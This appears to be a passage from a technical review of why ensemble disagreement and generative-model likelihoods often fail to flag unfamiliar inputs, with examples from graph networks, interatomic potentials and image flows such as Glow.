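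One possible reply is that a detector could ignore the noise and use only the variance due to w, which in this example stays 100 times larger at x = 10. Another is that uncertainty also stays high in any direction that the training data leave out. If the model had a second input that was always zero during training, the weight for that input would keep its original variance, and a non-zero value would still trigger a warning.

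An image classifier's features may have no direction that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for photographs of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A method that uses only the last layer cannot separate images that have the same features, whatever distribution it uses for the weights.

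Li and colleagues extend their criticism to deep ensembles, which also measure uncertainty about the solution rather than about where the input came from. But their data-growth experiment covers only the last layer. Complete networks trained from different starting weights can settle on different solutions even with a lot of data, so the experiment does not show how quickly a deep ensemble's disagreement would shrink.

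### Graph networks that learn nearly the same function

Some complete networks do converge. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks whose input is a graph, such as a road map or a molecule. In the type they tested, each layer updates every node by combining its value with its neighbours' values.

The researchers trained ensembles of five graph networks on eight datasets and measured how much more probability an ensemble gave to the true answers than a single network did. Earlier studies of image models had found gains of about 20%. The graph ensembles gained less than 1% on classification tasks and typically about 5% on numerical ones, with a maximum of about 14%. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results. Disagreement between the networks made up a small part of the total uncertainty.

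In a test under covariate shift, nodes in the two largest node datasets were ranked by how densely their neighbours were linked to one another. The models were trained on nodes with sparse neighbourhoods and tested on those with the densest. This made prediction much harder. The share of variance explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36 on the numerical task, and average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.47 on the classification task. The ensemble's gain in likelihood was below 3% on the first task and below 1% on the second. A likelihood gain does not measure how well disagreement ranks unfamiliar nodes, but gains this small give little sign that the members responded to the shift in different ways.

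The members computed nearly the same function with different weights. If their weights had been the same, averaging them would have given a network about as good as any member, but it generally gave a worse one.

Vieira and colleagues trace this agreement to smoothness. Combining each node with its neighbours tends to make neighbouring predictions similar, and the training labels fix the predictions at some of the nodes. Little freedom is left in between. They prove a bound on the variance among members, added up over all nodes. If the members fit the training labels exactly, it is

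V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here the roughness of a set of predictions is the sum of squared differences between the predictions at neighbouring nodes. The members' average roughness is at most ρ, and E_min is the lowest roughness of any predictions that fit the training labels. The number λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones, and a smaller λ allows more disagreement.

For example, three traffic sensors might stand in a row, with training labels of 40 and 50 km/h at the two ends. The smoothest prediction for the middle sensor is 45, which has a roughness of 5² + 5² = 50. An ensemble member that predicts 45 + e has a roughness of 50 + 2e². If the members' average roughness is at most 52, the average of e² is at most 1, and so is the variance among members. (Here λ is 2.) If an accident has slowed traffic at the middle sensor to 20 km/h, the members will still cluster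 around 45, with a spread of about 1 at most and an error of about 25.

The theorem does not guarantee that trained networks will be this smooth, since ρ depends on training as well as architecture, but results on real traffic data are consistent with the theorem. The task was to fill in missing speeds on a road network. The ensemble's predictions had a typical error of 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a constant guess. But its uncertainty was so low that its average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for the constant guess. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grew with distance from the labelled sensors, scored 0.98. Both beat the constant guess, so useful uncertainty was possible on this task.

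### Predictors of atomic energies

Materials scientists use neural networks called interatomic potentials to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The training data usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that is accurate but slow. These networks are good for testing ensembles because researchers can run DFT on an unfamiliar arrangement and compare the ensemble's error with its spread. A reliable warning would also be valuable in practice, since a long simulation can reach arrangements that the training data did not cover.

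Early results depended heavily on the material. *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (Kahle and Zipoli, 2022) trained eight networks for each of several systems. The aluminium surface networks were trained on simulations at up to 1,000 K and tested at 1,500 K. The water and benzene molecule networks were trained on low-energy arrangements and tested on higher-energy ones. Errors in the predicted forces were about ten times the spread of the networks' predictions for aluminium and water, but similar to the spread for benzene. For aluminium, arrangements with a large spread were hardly more likely to have large errors than arrangements picked at random. For water and benzene they were somewhat more likely to, though many of the flagged predictions were accurate.

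In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) tried a larger shift. They trained 30 networks on liquid silicon, reasoning that atoms in a liquid pass through many local arrangements. They tested the ensemble on eight crystal structures, on crystals with a missing or an extra atom, and on a surface. For the crystal structures, the error reached about five times the spread. As the atoms around the missing one relaxed into place, the spread changed by more than a factor of two while the error stayed near 1 electronvolt (eV). Along some other paths the spread fell as the error rose, so multiplying every spread by a constant would not have corrected the estimates.

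The ensemble members made similar mistakes even on liquid silicon, where their errors had an average correlation of 0.85. By the formulas for correlated errors in the previous section, the typical error of their average prediction is therefore about 2.4 times the spread of their predictions.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They used 4,788 configurations of carbon atoms in the form of diamond, graphite, and one or two layers of graphene, which is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Most of the configurations came from DFT simulations of atoms moving at 300 to 900 K. Others were single sheets of graphene stretched or compressed by up to 3%. They used 90% of the configurations for training and the rest for testing.

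The researchers built four ensembles of 100 networks each, all with the same design. One used bagging, and another gave each member different random starting weights. The third, a dropout ensemble, used copies of a single network, each with a random tenth of its hidden units switched off. The fourth, a snapshot ensemble, used copies of one network saved after every 100 passes through the training data.

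On familiar test configurations, the four ensembles were about equally accurate, with typical energy errors of 0.006 to 0.009 eV per atom. Spread and error were similar in size, but they were only weakly correlated in every ensemble except the bagging one. The bagging ensemble's spread was often too small, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues think this happened because successive moments of one simulation resemble each other, so resampling them produces nearly the same dataset. Snapshots gave almost the same results as separate random starts but required training only one network.

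The researchers tested unfamiliar arrangements by computing *cold curves*, which show how the energy per atom of a perfect crystal at absolute zero changes with the spacing between its atoms. The energy is lowest at the natural spacing and rises when the crystal is compressed or stretched. The researchers varied the spacing by 10% in each direction and compared the ensembles' curves with DFT.

Near the natural spacing of graphene and graphite, the DFT values fell within one standard deviation of the ensembles' predictions. Under strong compression or stretching, the predictions moved away from the DFT values, and in many cases the spread grew too slowly to reflect the error. The ensembles did much worse on diamond. Most DFT values lay outside the spread, and when the crystal was stretched, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising. The training set contained 759 diamond configurations,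 but an analysis of the positions of neighbouring atoms showed that these configurations hardly overlapped with the perfect crystals of the cold curve.

When the researchers extended the range for graphene and graphite to 20%, they found the same pattern for all three materials and all four ensembles. The spread rose a little as the spacing left the range of the training data, but more slowly than the error. Further out, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. SchNet, a graph network for atoms that they trained on the same data, was also overconfident outside the training range, and in some cases its spread levelled off too.

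Because of this pattern, an alarm with a fixed threshold may miss a simulation that starts far outside the training data or jumps there, though it may catch one that drifts out slowly through the region of high spread. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that spread can indicate that a network has begun to extrapolate but is not a reliable measure of how far it has gone.

The researchers also computed phonon dispersion curves, which describe how fast a crystal vibrates in different patterns. For graphene and graphite, most of the true curves fell within the spread of the ensembles' predictions. For diamond, the ensembles made large errors and the true values again fell outside the spread. This time the spread was wide, so an engineer would have had some warning that the results were unreliable, but not of how unreliable.

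Nobody has fully explained why the spread falls. One possible cause was the networks' activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens for large inputs and might make members insensitive to further changes. For graphene, the last layer's outputs were at their limits under extreme compression, where the spread was low. They varied more under milder compression, where the spread was high. But they were also at their limits near the natural spacing, where the network was working normally.

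More favourable evidence comes from *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023), which compared ensembles with three methods that need only one network and use less compute. In *mean-variance estimation*, the network predicts its own error variance along with its answer. In *evidential regression*, it predicts the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. The third method fits a mixture of normal distributions to the network's internal features and flags inputs whose features have low density under that mixture.

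The researchers used three datasets. The test cases for the first, a set of small organic molecules, came from the same simulations as the training data. The other two, ammonia and silica glass, required extrapolation. For ammonia, they trained on 78 low-energy shapes of the molecule and tested on 200 with energies up to 100 kilocalories per mole. For silica glass, they trained on 1,590 structures of 699 atoms each and tested on 402 others, including high-energy fractures. They judged each method mainly by how well it ranked the predictions by error. They also used each method to choose new training examples, and checked whether the retrained potentials gave stable simulations.

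No method was best on every measure, but ensembles were good at ranking errors outside the training data and produced the most robust potentials. Mean-variance estimation worked only on familiar molecules. The mixture model did better on unfamiliar structures, and evidential regression was never the best choice. A team that can train several networks therefore has a reason to prefer an ensemble to these alternatives, even if the ensemble's spread underestimates the size of its errors.

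### When disagreement is informative

These results conflict partly because the studies tested different properties of the spread. Ranking predictions by error requires only that the spread be larger where the error is larger, whereas an error bar must also be the right size. Tan and colleagues mostly tested the ranking. An ensemble whose error is always ten times its spread would rank every prediction perfectly, but its error bars would be ten times too small.

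In the silicon study, the ensemble's spread detected unfamiliar arrangements fairly well but was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The spread on crystals and defects was generally much larger than on liquid silicon, where it stayed below about 2 thousandths of an eV per atom. An alarm set at that level would have flagged the unfamiliar cases the researchers discuss. But two of the crystal structures had similar spreads, and the ensemble was quite accurate for one and ranked the other's stability incorrectly. Lu and colleagues object that retraining after every such alarm would defeat the purpose of a potential that can handle new situations.

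How well the spread reflects error also depends on the size and kind of shift. The benzene and silicon studies both used NequIP, a network design that builds in the symmetries of three-dimensional space. For benzene, which remained the same molecule at higher energies, 90% of force errors were below 1.4 times the spread. For silicon, the shift was from a liquid to crystals, and the spread was far too small. In the carbon results, too, spread tracked error best close to the training data. But the aluminium ensemble, which used a different design, was overconfident by a factor of ten after a mild shift, a rise in temperature from 1,000 to 1,500 K.

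More data of the same kind do not seem to help much. Lu and colleagues varied the silicon training set from 500 to 5,000 configurations and found no useful relationship between spread and error at any size. In the same study, adding ensemble members helped only up to about 30, where the spread levelled off at 2 to 2.5 times its size with four. A small ensemble can therefore understate the disagreement that the same training procedure would produce with more members.

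### Making the members differ

If members agree because they are too similar, an obvious fix is to make them more different. Jain and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, rewards disagreement on random inputs. Other researchers have varied each member's data, design or training, with mixed success.

For silicon, Lu and colleagues trained eight ensembles on different samples from the same pool of liquid configurations, but the errors were at least as strongly correlated as before, at 0.88. Each sample still contained only liquid silicon, so none of the networks learned anything about crystals that the others did not.

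Varying the networks' design worked better in a very small problem. Kahle and Zipoli trained an ensemble of networks on ten examples of the energy of two atoms at different distances. When all the networks used the same activation function, they made similar errors at distances without data. Depending on the function, they all overestimated or all underestimated the energy at long distances. When the researchers gave each hidden unit a randomly chosen activation function, the networks' predictions spread out at long distances and the uncertainty estimate improved. At short distances, all the networks still made the energy rise too gently.

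Mixing network designs has shown less benefit in image classification. Abe and colleagues drew on 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models to form ensembles of four networks with similar accuracy but often different architectures. These mixed ensembles were no more accurate on shifted images than their accuracy on familiar images would predict. The test measured only how well the ensembles predicted, so mixing designs could still make their disagreement a better warning of unfamiliar inputs.

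Kurniawan and colleagues tried to increase variety in the dropout ensemble by switching off a larger share of its units. For stretched diamond, the spread grew and came closer to the error. For compressed diamond, both the spread and the error stayed about the same. With 80% of the units off, the network could no longer learn the shape of the curve and predicted nearly the same energy everywhere. Accuracy on stretched diamond improved at higher dropout rates, but the researchers regard this as incidental.

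These experiments suggest that greater variety within an ensemble is not enough. An engineer can widen the spread of predictions by changing the training, but needs true answers for unfamiliar inputs to know how wide it should be. DFT could supply those answers for the carbon crystals. Kahle and Zipoli advise calibrating the alarm threshold on a validation set for each system and design, but this helps only if that set resembles the inputs the predictor will receive.

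A full Bayesian calculation can do better than an ordinary ensemble. For the two-atom problem, Kahle and Zipoli drew 100 sets of weights from the posterior. The spread of the resulting predictions rose sharply at short and long distances, and slightly in a gap between training examples. But the network had only one input and 64 hidden units, and they considered the method too complex and computationally demanding to extend to their larger potentials in the same study.

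Kurniawan and colleagues suggest measuring an input's distance from the training data as well as ensemble disagreement, and examining which regions the data cover poorly. A distance measure compares the input with the training data directly, so it can give a warning even when all the ensemble members agree. The benzene results offer some support for this approach, since atoms whose surroundings fell outside the range of the training examples could have larger errors.

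## Why generative models can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood

A generative model of the training inputs offers a more direct test of familiarity than ensemble disagreement. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using such a model to reject any input with a low probability density. The predictor has probably seen few examples where the density is low, so there is little reason to trust its answer there. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes a common version of the rule, which sets the density threshold so that 95% of the training distribution lies above it.

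The proposal became more attractive once deep generative models could estimate densities for images. But tests in 2018 showed that these models often assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

### How generative models compute a likelihood

In this field, the *likelihood* of an input is the density p(x) that the model assigns to it, and researchers usually report its logarithm. Three kinds of generative model compute it in different ways.

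An *autoregressive* model, such as PixelCNN, goes through an image one value at a time and predicts each value from the earlier ones. Its log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actual values:

ln p(x) = Σ_i ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Language models compute the probability of a text in the same way, which is the basis of the measure called perplexity.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) represents each image with a set of hidden variables and reconstructs the image from them. Computing the exact likelihood of an image would require averaging over every possible setting of these variables, so a VAE usually computes a lower bound on the likelihood instead.

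A *normalizing flow* transforms an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length, using an invertible function f. Training adjusts f so that the transformed training images follow a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact likelihood:

ln p(x) = ln p_Z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the *volume term*, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, if heights have a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, f(x) = (x − 170)/10 turns them into standard Gaussian values. A height of 170 cm becomes 0, where the standard Gaussian density is 0.40. Since f squeezes every 10 cm into one unit, the density at 170 cm is a tenth of that, or 0.04 per centimetre.

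Researchers often convert log-likelihoods into *bits per dimension*:

BPD = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of values in the input, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a small colour image. A lower BPD means a higher likelihood. A model that treated all 256 brightness levels as equally likely for every value would score 8. (Pixel values are whole numbers, so researchers add a little random noise to them, which makes a density comparable to a probability.)

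### The experiments that overturned the proposal

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one Glow model, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST's small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then measured the likelihood each model assigned to unfamiliar images of the same size as its training images.

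| Training data | BPD of familiar test images | BPD of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The unfamiliar images had higher likelihoods in both cases. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers. A detector that followed Bishop's rule would therefore accept the SVHN house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was meant to accept.

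Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with a PixelCNN and a VAE. Glows trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet also gave house numbers (SVHN) a higher likelihood than the kind of images they were trained on. The CIFAR-10 model did so throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows did not help either. A likelihood threshold would easily have caught images of random noise, which scored 15.8 bits per dimension, but it would have missed a uniform grey image, which scored only 0.589.

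The effect was also asymmetric. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST correctly gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested five pairs of datasets in both directions with a different flow, ResFlow. The table gives the AUROC for using low likelihood to detect the dataset that the model wasn't trained on.

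| Pair | Trained on the first | Trained on the second |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.026 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.028 | 0.995 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.016 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.635 | 0.582 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.880 | 0.979 |

An AUROC of 0.026 means that the SVHN image had the higher likelihood in more than 97% of pairs. Unlike Glow, ResFlow detected most MNIST digits. The architecture may not be the only reason for this difference, because Kim and Yoon enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels.

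Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. The first term, the density of z, was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be for unfamiliar data, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed this difference. They therefore trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, but it still assigned SVHN a higher likelihood than the training data.

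This constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image, which they assumed to be the same for both datasets. The expected log-likelihood of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10 is then approximately

(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / (2σ²)

The three numbers are how much more CIFAR-10 varies than SVHN in each colour channel, summed over pixel positions. σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z. The a's depend on the learned weights, but they are squared and so cannot make a term negative. The formula therefore gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever weights the model learns. SVHN images have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around it, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution.

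The analysis predicts that reducing the variation among images should raise their likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets. The formula does not cover ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies, so other researchers looked for more general explanations.

### High density where there is almost no probability

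The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more than the density.

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, illustrates this. Its log density is

ln p(x) = −(3,072/2) ln 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the squared length of x, the sum of its squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so samples have a squared length near 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. If we multiply a sample by one half, its squared length falls to about 768. The log density rises by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats, or about 0.54 bits per dimension.

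The Gaussian has a far higher density at the shrunken samples than at real ones, yet it almost never produces anything like them. Shrinking a region by half in every direction divides its volume by 2^3072 but raises the density only by a factor of about 2^1662. The probability that a sample has a squared length of 768 or less is below 1 in 10^424.

Nearly all samples fall in the *typical set*, where the log density is close to its average. For this Gaussian, the standard deviation of the log density is about 39 nats, so the log density of the shrunken samples is about 29 standard deviations above average. Images of house numbers may likewise lie in a region where the CIFAR-10 distribution has high density but almost no total probability. If so, a detector should reject likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low.

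A two-sided test of this kind would catch the shrunken samples, but that doesn't show the explanation is right for images. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) points out that the same test would also work if the model had overestimated the density of house-number images.

They also question why the typical set should define what is familiar. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. In a thousand tosses, the typical sequences have about 750 heads, but the most probable single sequence is a thousand heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable, so the typical set's small size and high probability do not justify excluding the all-heads sequence. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about the Gaussian, where the origin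 is highly atypical in its length but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates.

Some unfamiliar data would pass both kinds of likelihood test. In a two-dimensional example, Zhang and colleagues move samples from a Gaussian onto a diagonal line without changing their distance from the centre, so their densities stay the same. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, except in degenerate cases, any score that reduces an input to one number will detect some outside distribution no better than chance. Anyone who claims that a detector works therefore has to specify which outside distributions it covers.

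### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density is a questionable measure of familiarity, even in one dimension and with a perfect model. The density can change when we describe the same objects by different numbers.

For example, suppose a quantity x lies between 0 and 1, with 90% of cases spread evenly over the lower half and 10% spread evenly over the upper half. The density is 1.8 in the lower half and 0.2 in the upper half, so a density threshold can flag the upper half as unusual. Replacing x with its percentile rank makes the density 1 everywhere, and no density threshold can then separate the two groups.

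The Gaussian example is just as sensitive to the choice of coordinates. In ordinary coordinates, halving a sample's distance from the centre raises its log density by 1,152 nats. If we instead describe points by their distance from the centre and a set of angles, the density is multiplied by the distance to the power 3,071, and the same change lowers the log density by about 977 nats.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful model, whether an anomaly detector flags a point should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Neither rejecting low-density points nor the typical-set test meets this requirement. They also show that a suitable change of coordinates can put the points in almost any order by density.

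These mathematical constructions show what can go wrong, but they do not establish what went wrong with Glow or explain why ordinary pixel coordinates so often favour simple images. Zhang and colleagues also object that the argument assumes a density above zero everywhere. If the training distribution cannot produce a house number, the density there is zero, and no change of coordinates can raise it above that of a familiar image. A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor.

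### Flows learn local pixel patterns

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the models. Flows such as Glow and RealNVP consist of *coupling layers*. Each layer leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to transform the rest:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

Here x is a value to be transformed, and a neural network computes t and s from the unchanged values. The layer adds the sum of all the s values to the volume term, so a large s raises the likelihood. But a large s also magnifies x + t, which lowers the density of z unless x + t is close to zero. To get a high likelihood, the network has to predict x accurately, so that −t is close to x. If it can predict one pixel ten times as precisely as another, s can be larger by ln 10 for the first, which adds about 3.3 bits to the log-likelihood.

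Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can predict many pixels without recognising the object. In a common flow design, unchanged and transformed pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each transformed pixel from its unchanged neighbours. A flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on clothing images (FashionMNIST) also predicted the transformed pixels of handwritten digits (MNIST) well, especially in the uniform background. MNIST has smoother textures than FashionMNIST, and SVHN has smoother textures than CIFAR-10. This would explain why flows trained on the more textured dataset in each pair give the smoother one a higher likelihood, but not the reverse.

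Removing the neighbours did not prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow whose layers alternately transformed the top and bottom halves of the image. The first layer predicted its half poorly, but the next two predicted theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it. Without that information, a network trained only on clothing could not infer the top of a digit from the bottom.

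The explanation also predicts that a flow less able to copy local detail should detect unfamiliar images better. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers did help a flow trained on images of clothing detect digits. Training flows on features from another network, which contain more information about the objects in an image, also improved detection.

The bits-per-dimension figures from Nalisnick and colleagues show how well these general patterns transfer. A Glow model trained on house numbers scored 2.057 on new house numbers. One trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.389 on the same images, only 0.33 worse, without any training on house numbers.

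Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues approximated likelihood using the training loss of a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. This method detected wildlife photographs from iNaturalist fairly well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. When they added noise to the textures, the model often reconstructed them accurately even though it had never trained on them.

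### A small modelling error is enough

Zhang and colleagues attribute the paradox to errors in the models' estimates. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number. A perfect model would then assign such images a density of zero, so any model that assigns them a high density must be wrong.

A tiny error can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, even in models that generate convincing images and never seem to generate house numbers. Suppose there are one million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible unfamiliar ones. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the first group to the second, each unfamiliar image becomes, on average, slightly more likely than each familiar one.

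| | Number of images | Total probability | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.99 in a million |
| Unfamiliar | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in a million |

Each unfamiliar image is now slightly more likely than each familiar one, yet 99% of the generated images are familiar. The average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by only 0.01 nats. If there were only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability would have the same effect and lower that average by only 0.0001 nats. Inspecting generated images or measuring the likelihood of test data would probably not reveal such an error.

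The argument holds only if the unfamiliar images form a much smaller set than the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues cannot measure the sizes of these sets for real image collections, but they find the difference plausible because many more combinations of pixels produce a rough texture than a smooth one.

More direct evidence comes from changing the training. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can assign low likelihoods to a particular outside dataset if training penalises high likelihoods on it. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, without reducing the likelihood of familiar images. Models without the paradox can therefore fit the training data equally well, but ordinary training does not produce them.

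### Simple images can be dense without being probable

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains in more detail how a model can assign a high density to images it never generates. It uses *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which data vary around a point. This number is 2 for points on a sheet of paper, even though the sheet lies in three-dimensional space, and 1 for points on a thread.

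Suppose a model places 99% of its probability around a thin sheet and 1% around a thin thread far away. The sheet has a standard deviation of 0.001 in one direction and the thread has the same in two, while both extend by 1 in their long directions. The probability density at the thread's centre is about ten times that at the sheet's, because the thread has 1/99 of the sheet's probability in 1/1,000 of its volume. Yet only about one in a hundred of the model's samples would come from the thread.

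If simple images have a lower intrinsic dimension than complex ones, this explains the asymmetry. A model trained on complex images can assign a high density to simple ones while giving them almost no total probability. A model trained on simple images would have to give complex ones a large share of its total probability to assign them a similarly high density, so it would often generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues found the paradox in diffusion models as well as flows. A flow trained on clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to its own generated pictures, as expected if the digits occupied a dense but tiny region. They confirmed their explanation with a detector that also checks intrinsic dimension, which matched or outperformed other methods based on the same models. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim,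 Phee and Yoon, 2026) reports estimates that also support this explanation for one pair of datasets. SVHN has a lower intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10, at about 19 versus 26 by one method and 7 versus 11 by another.

Geometry alone doesn't explain why the dense region contains real house numbers or digits. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the local pixel patterns that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

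### The entropy of the incoming data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If inputs come from a distribution Q, their expected log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

E_Q[ln p_θ] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q)

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P_θ), measures how poorly the model fits Q and is never negative. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is high for varied data and does not depend on the model. Unfamiliar data should have a larger KL divergence than familiar data, but their entropy may be so much lower that their expected likelihood is still higher.

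In the Gaussian example, shrinking the samples by half lowers their entropy by 3,072 × ln 2, or about 2,129 nats. The KL divergence of the shrunken samples from the original Gaussian is about 977 nats. The difference is the log-likelihood gain of 1,152 nats found above, which occurs even though the model is perfect.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when a model that gives unfamiliar data a higher likelihood on average will do so for nearly every input. The probability that an unfamiliar input has a higher likelihood than a familiar one is at least 1 − v/g², where g is the average gap in log-likelihood and v is the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. For the Gaussian, v is 1,632, so the shrunken sample has the higher density at least 99.8% of the time.

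If low entropy causes the paradox, adding random noise to the unfamiliar images should remove it. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and measured their likelihood under Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and was close to 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or two to three of the 256 brightness levels. They also proved a lower bound on the expected advantage of familiar data:

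(d/2) ln(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_θ)

Here d is the number of dimensions, P is the familiar distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to Q. Only the first term depends on σ, and it increases with σ. The bound can be negative, so it guarantees the correct order only when σ is large enough.

The experiment fits the entropy explanation, but it also fits Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation, because noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, and that would lower the likelihood too.

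In another test, Kim and Yoon replaced each image entirely with random noise, making the noise stronger for images that a separate pretrained network scored as less similar to the training data. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUROC of the flow's likelihood rose from 0.026 to 0.994. The similarity score alone reached 0.995, so the flow added no useful information. Still, the test shows that a flow's likelihood can depend strongly on the amount of randomness in an input, even when the input has no content.

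### Would a better model solve the problem?

Many of these explanations are compatible. Local pixel patterns explain which unfamiliar images get a higher likelihood because of the model's errors, and low intrinsic dimension explains how those images can have high probability density without appearing among the generated samples. The main disagreement is about whether a perfect model would also fail.

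Le Lan and Dinh, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, show that even a perfect model can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood, while Zhang and colleagues argue that it would not for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The answer depends on whether the two distributions overlap. If the familiar distribution can never produce the unfamiliar images, a perfect model assigns them zero density and detects them all. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this, since the KL divergence between the distributions would then be infinite and outweigh any difference in entropy. They therefore agree that poor model fit may be part of the reason real models give such images a higher likelihood.

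Zhang and colleagues assume that the true image distributions do not overlap, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this. The assumption is convincing for house numbers and photographs of animals, but less so for slightly blurred photographs or rare cases that belong to the training distribution. Where distributions do overlap, a more accurate density model may be a worse detector.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives lower likelihoods to values farther from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean far below 0 gives lower likelihoods to higher values, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible for this pair. The second model does better because its error happens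 to make likelihood fall in the direction of the shift.

Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect with images. They treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so they knew the true density exactly, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true density. Yet it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true density.

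Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in models of image features. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, to the features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes for ImageNet images. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with a generic one that treats all feature directions alike. The likelihood of familiar images fell, but detection of images from new classes improved at every step. They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Detection was poor for the flows with the lowest likelihoods, improved as likelihood rose, and then got worse.

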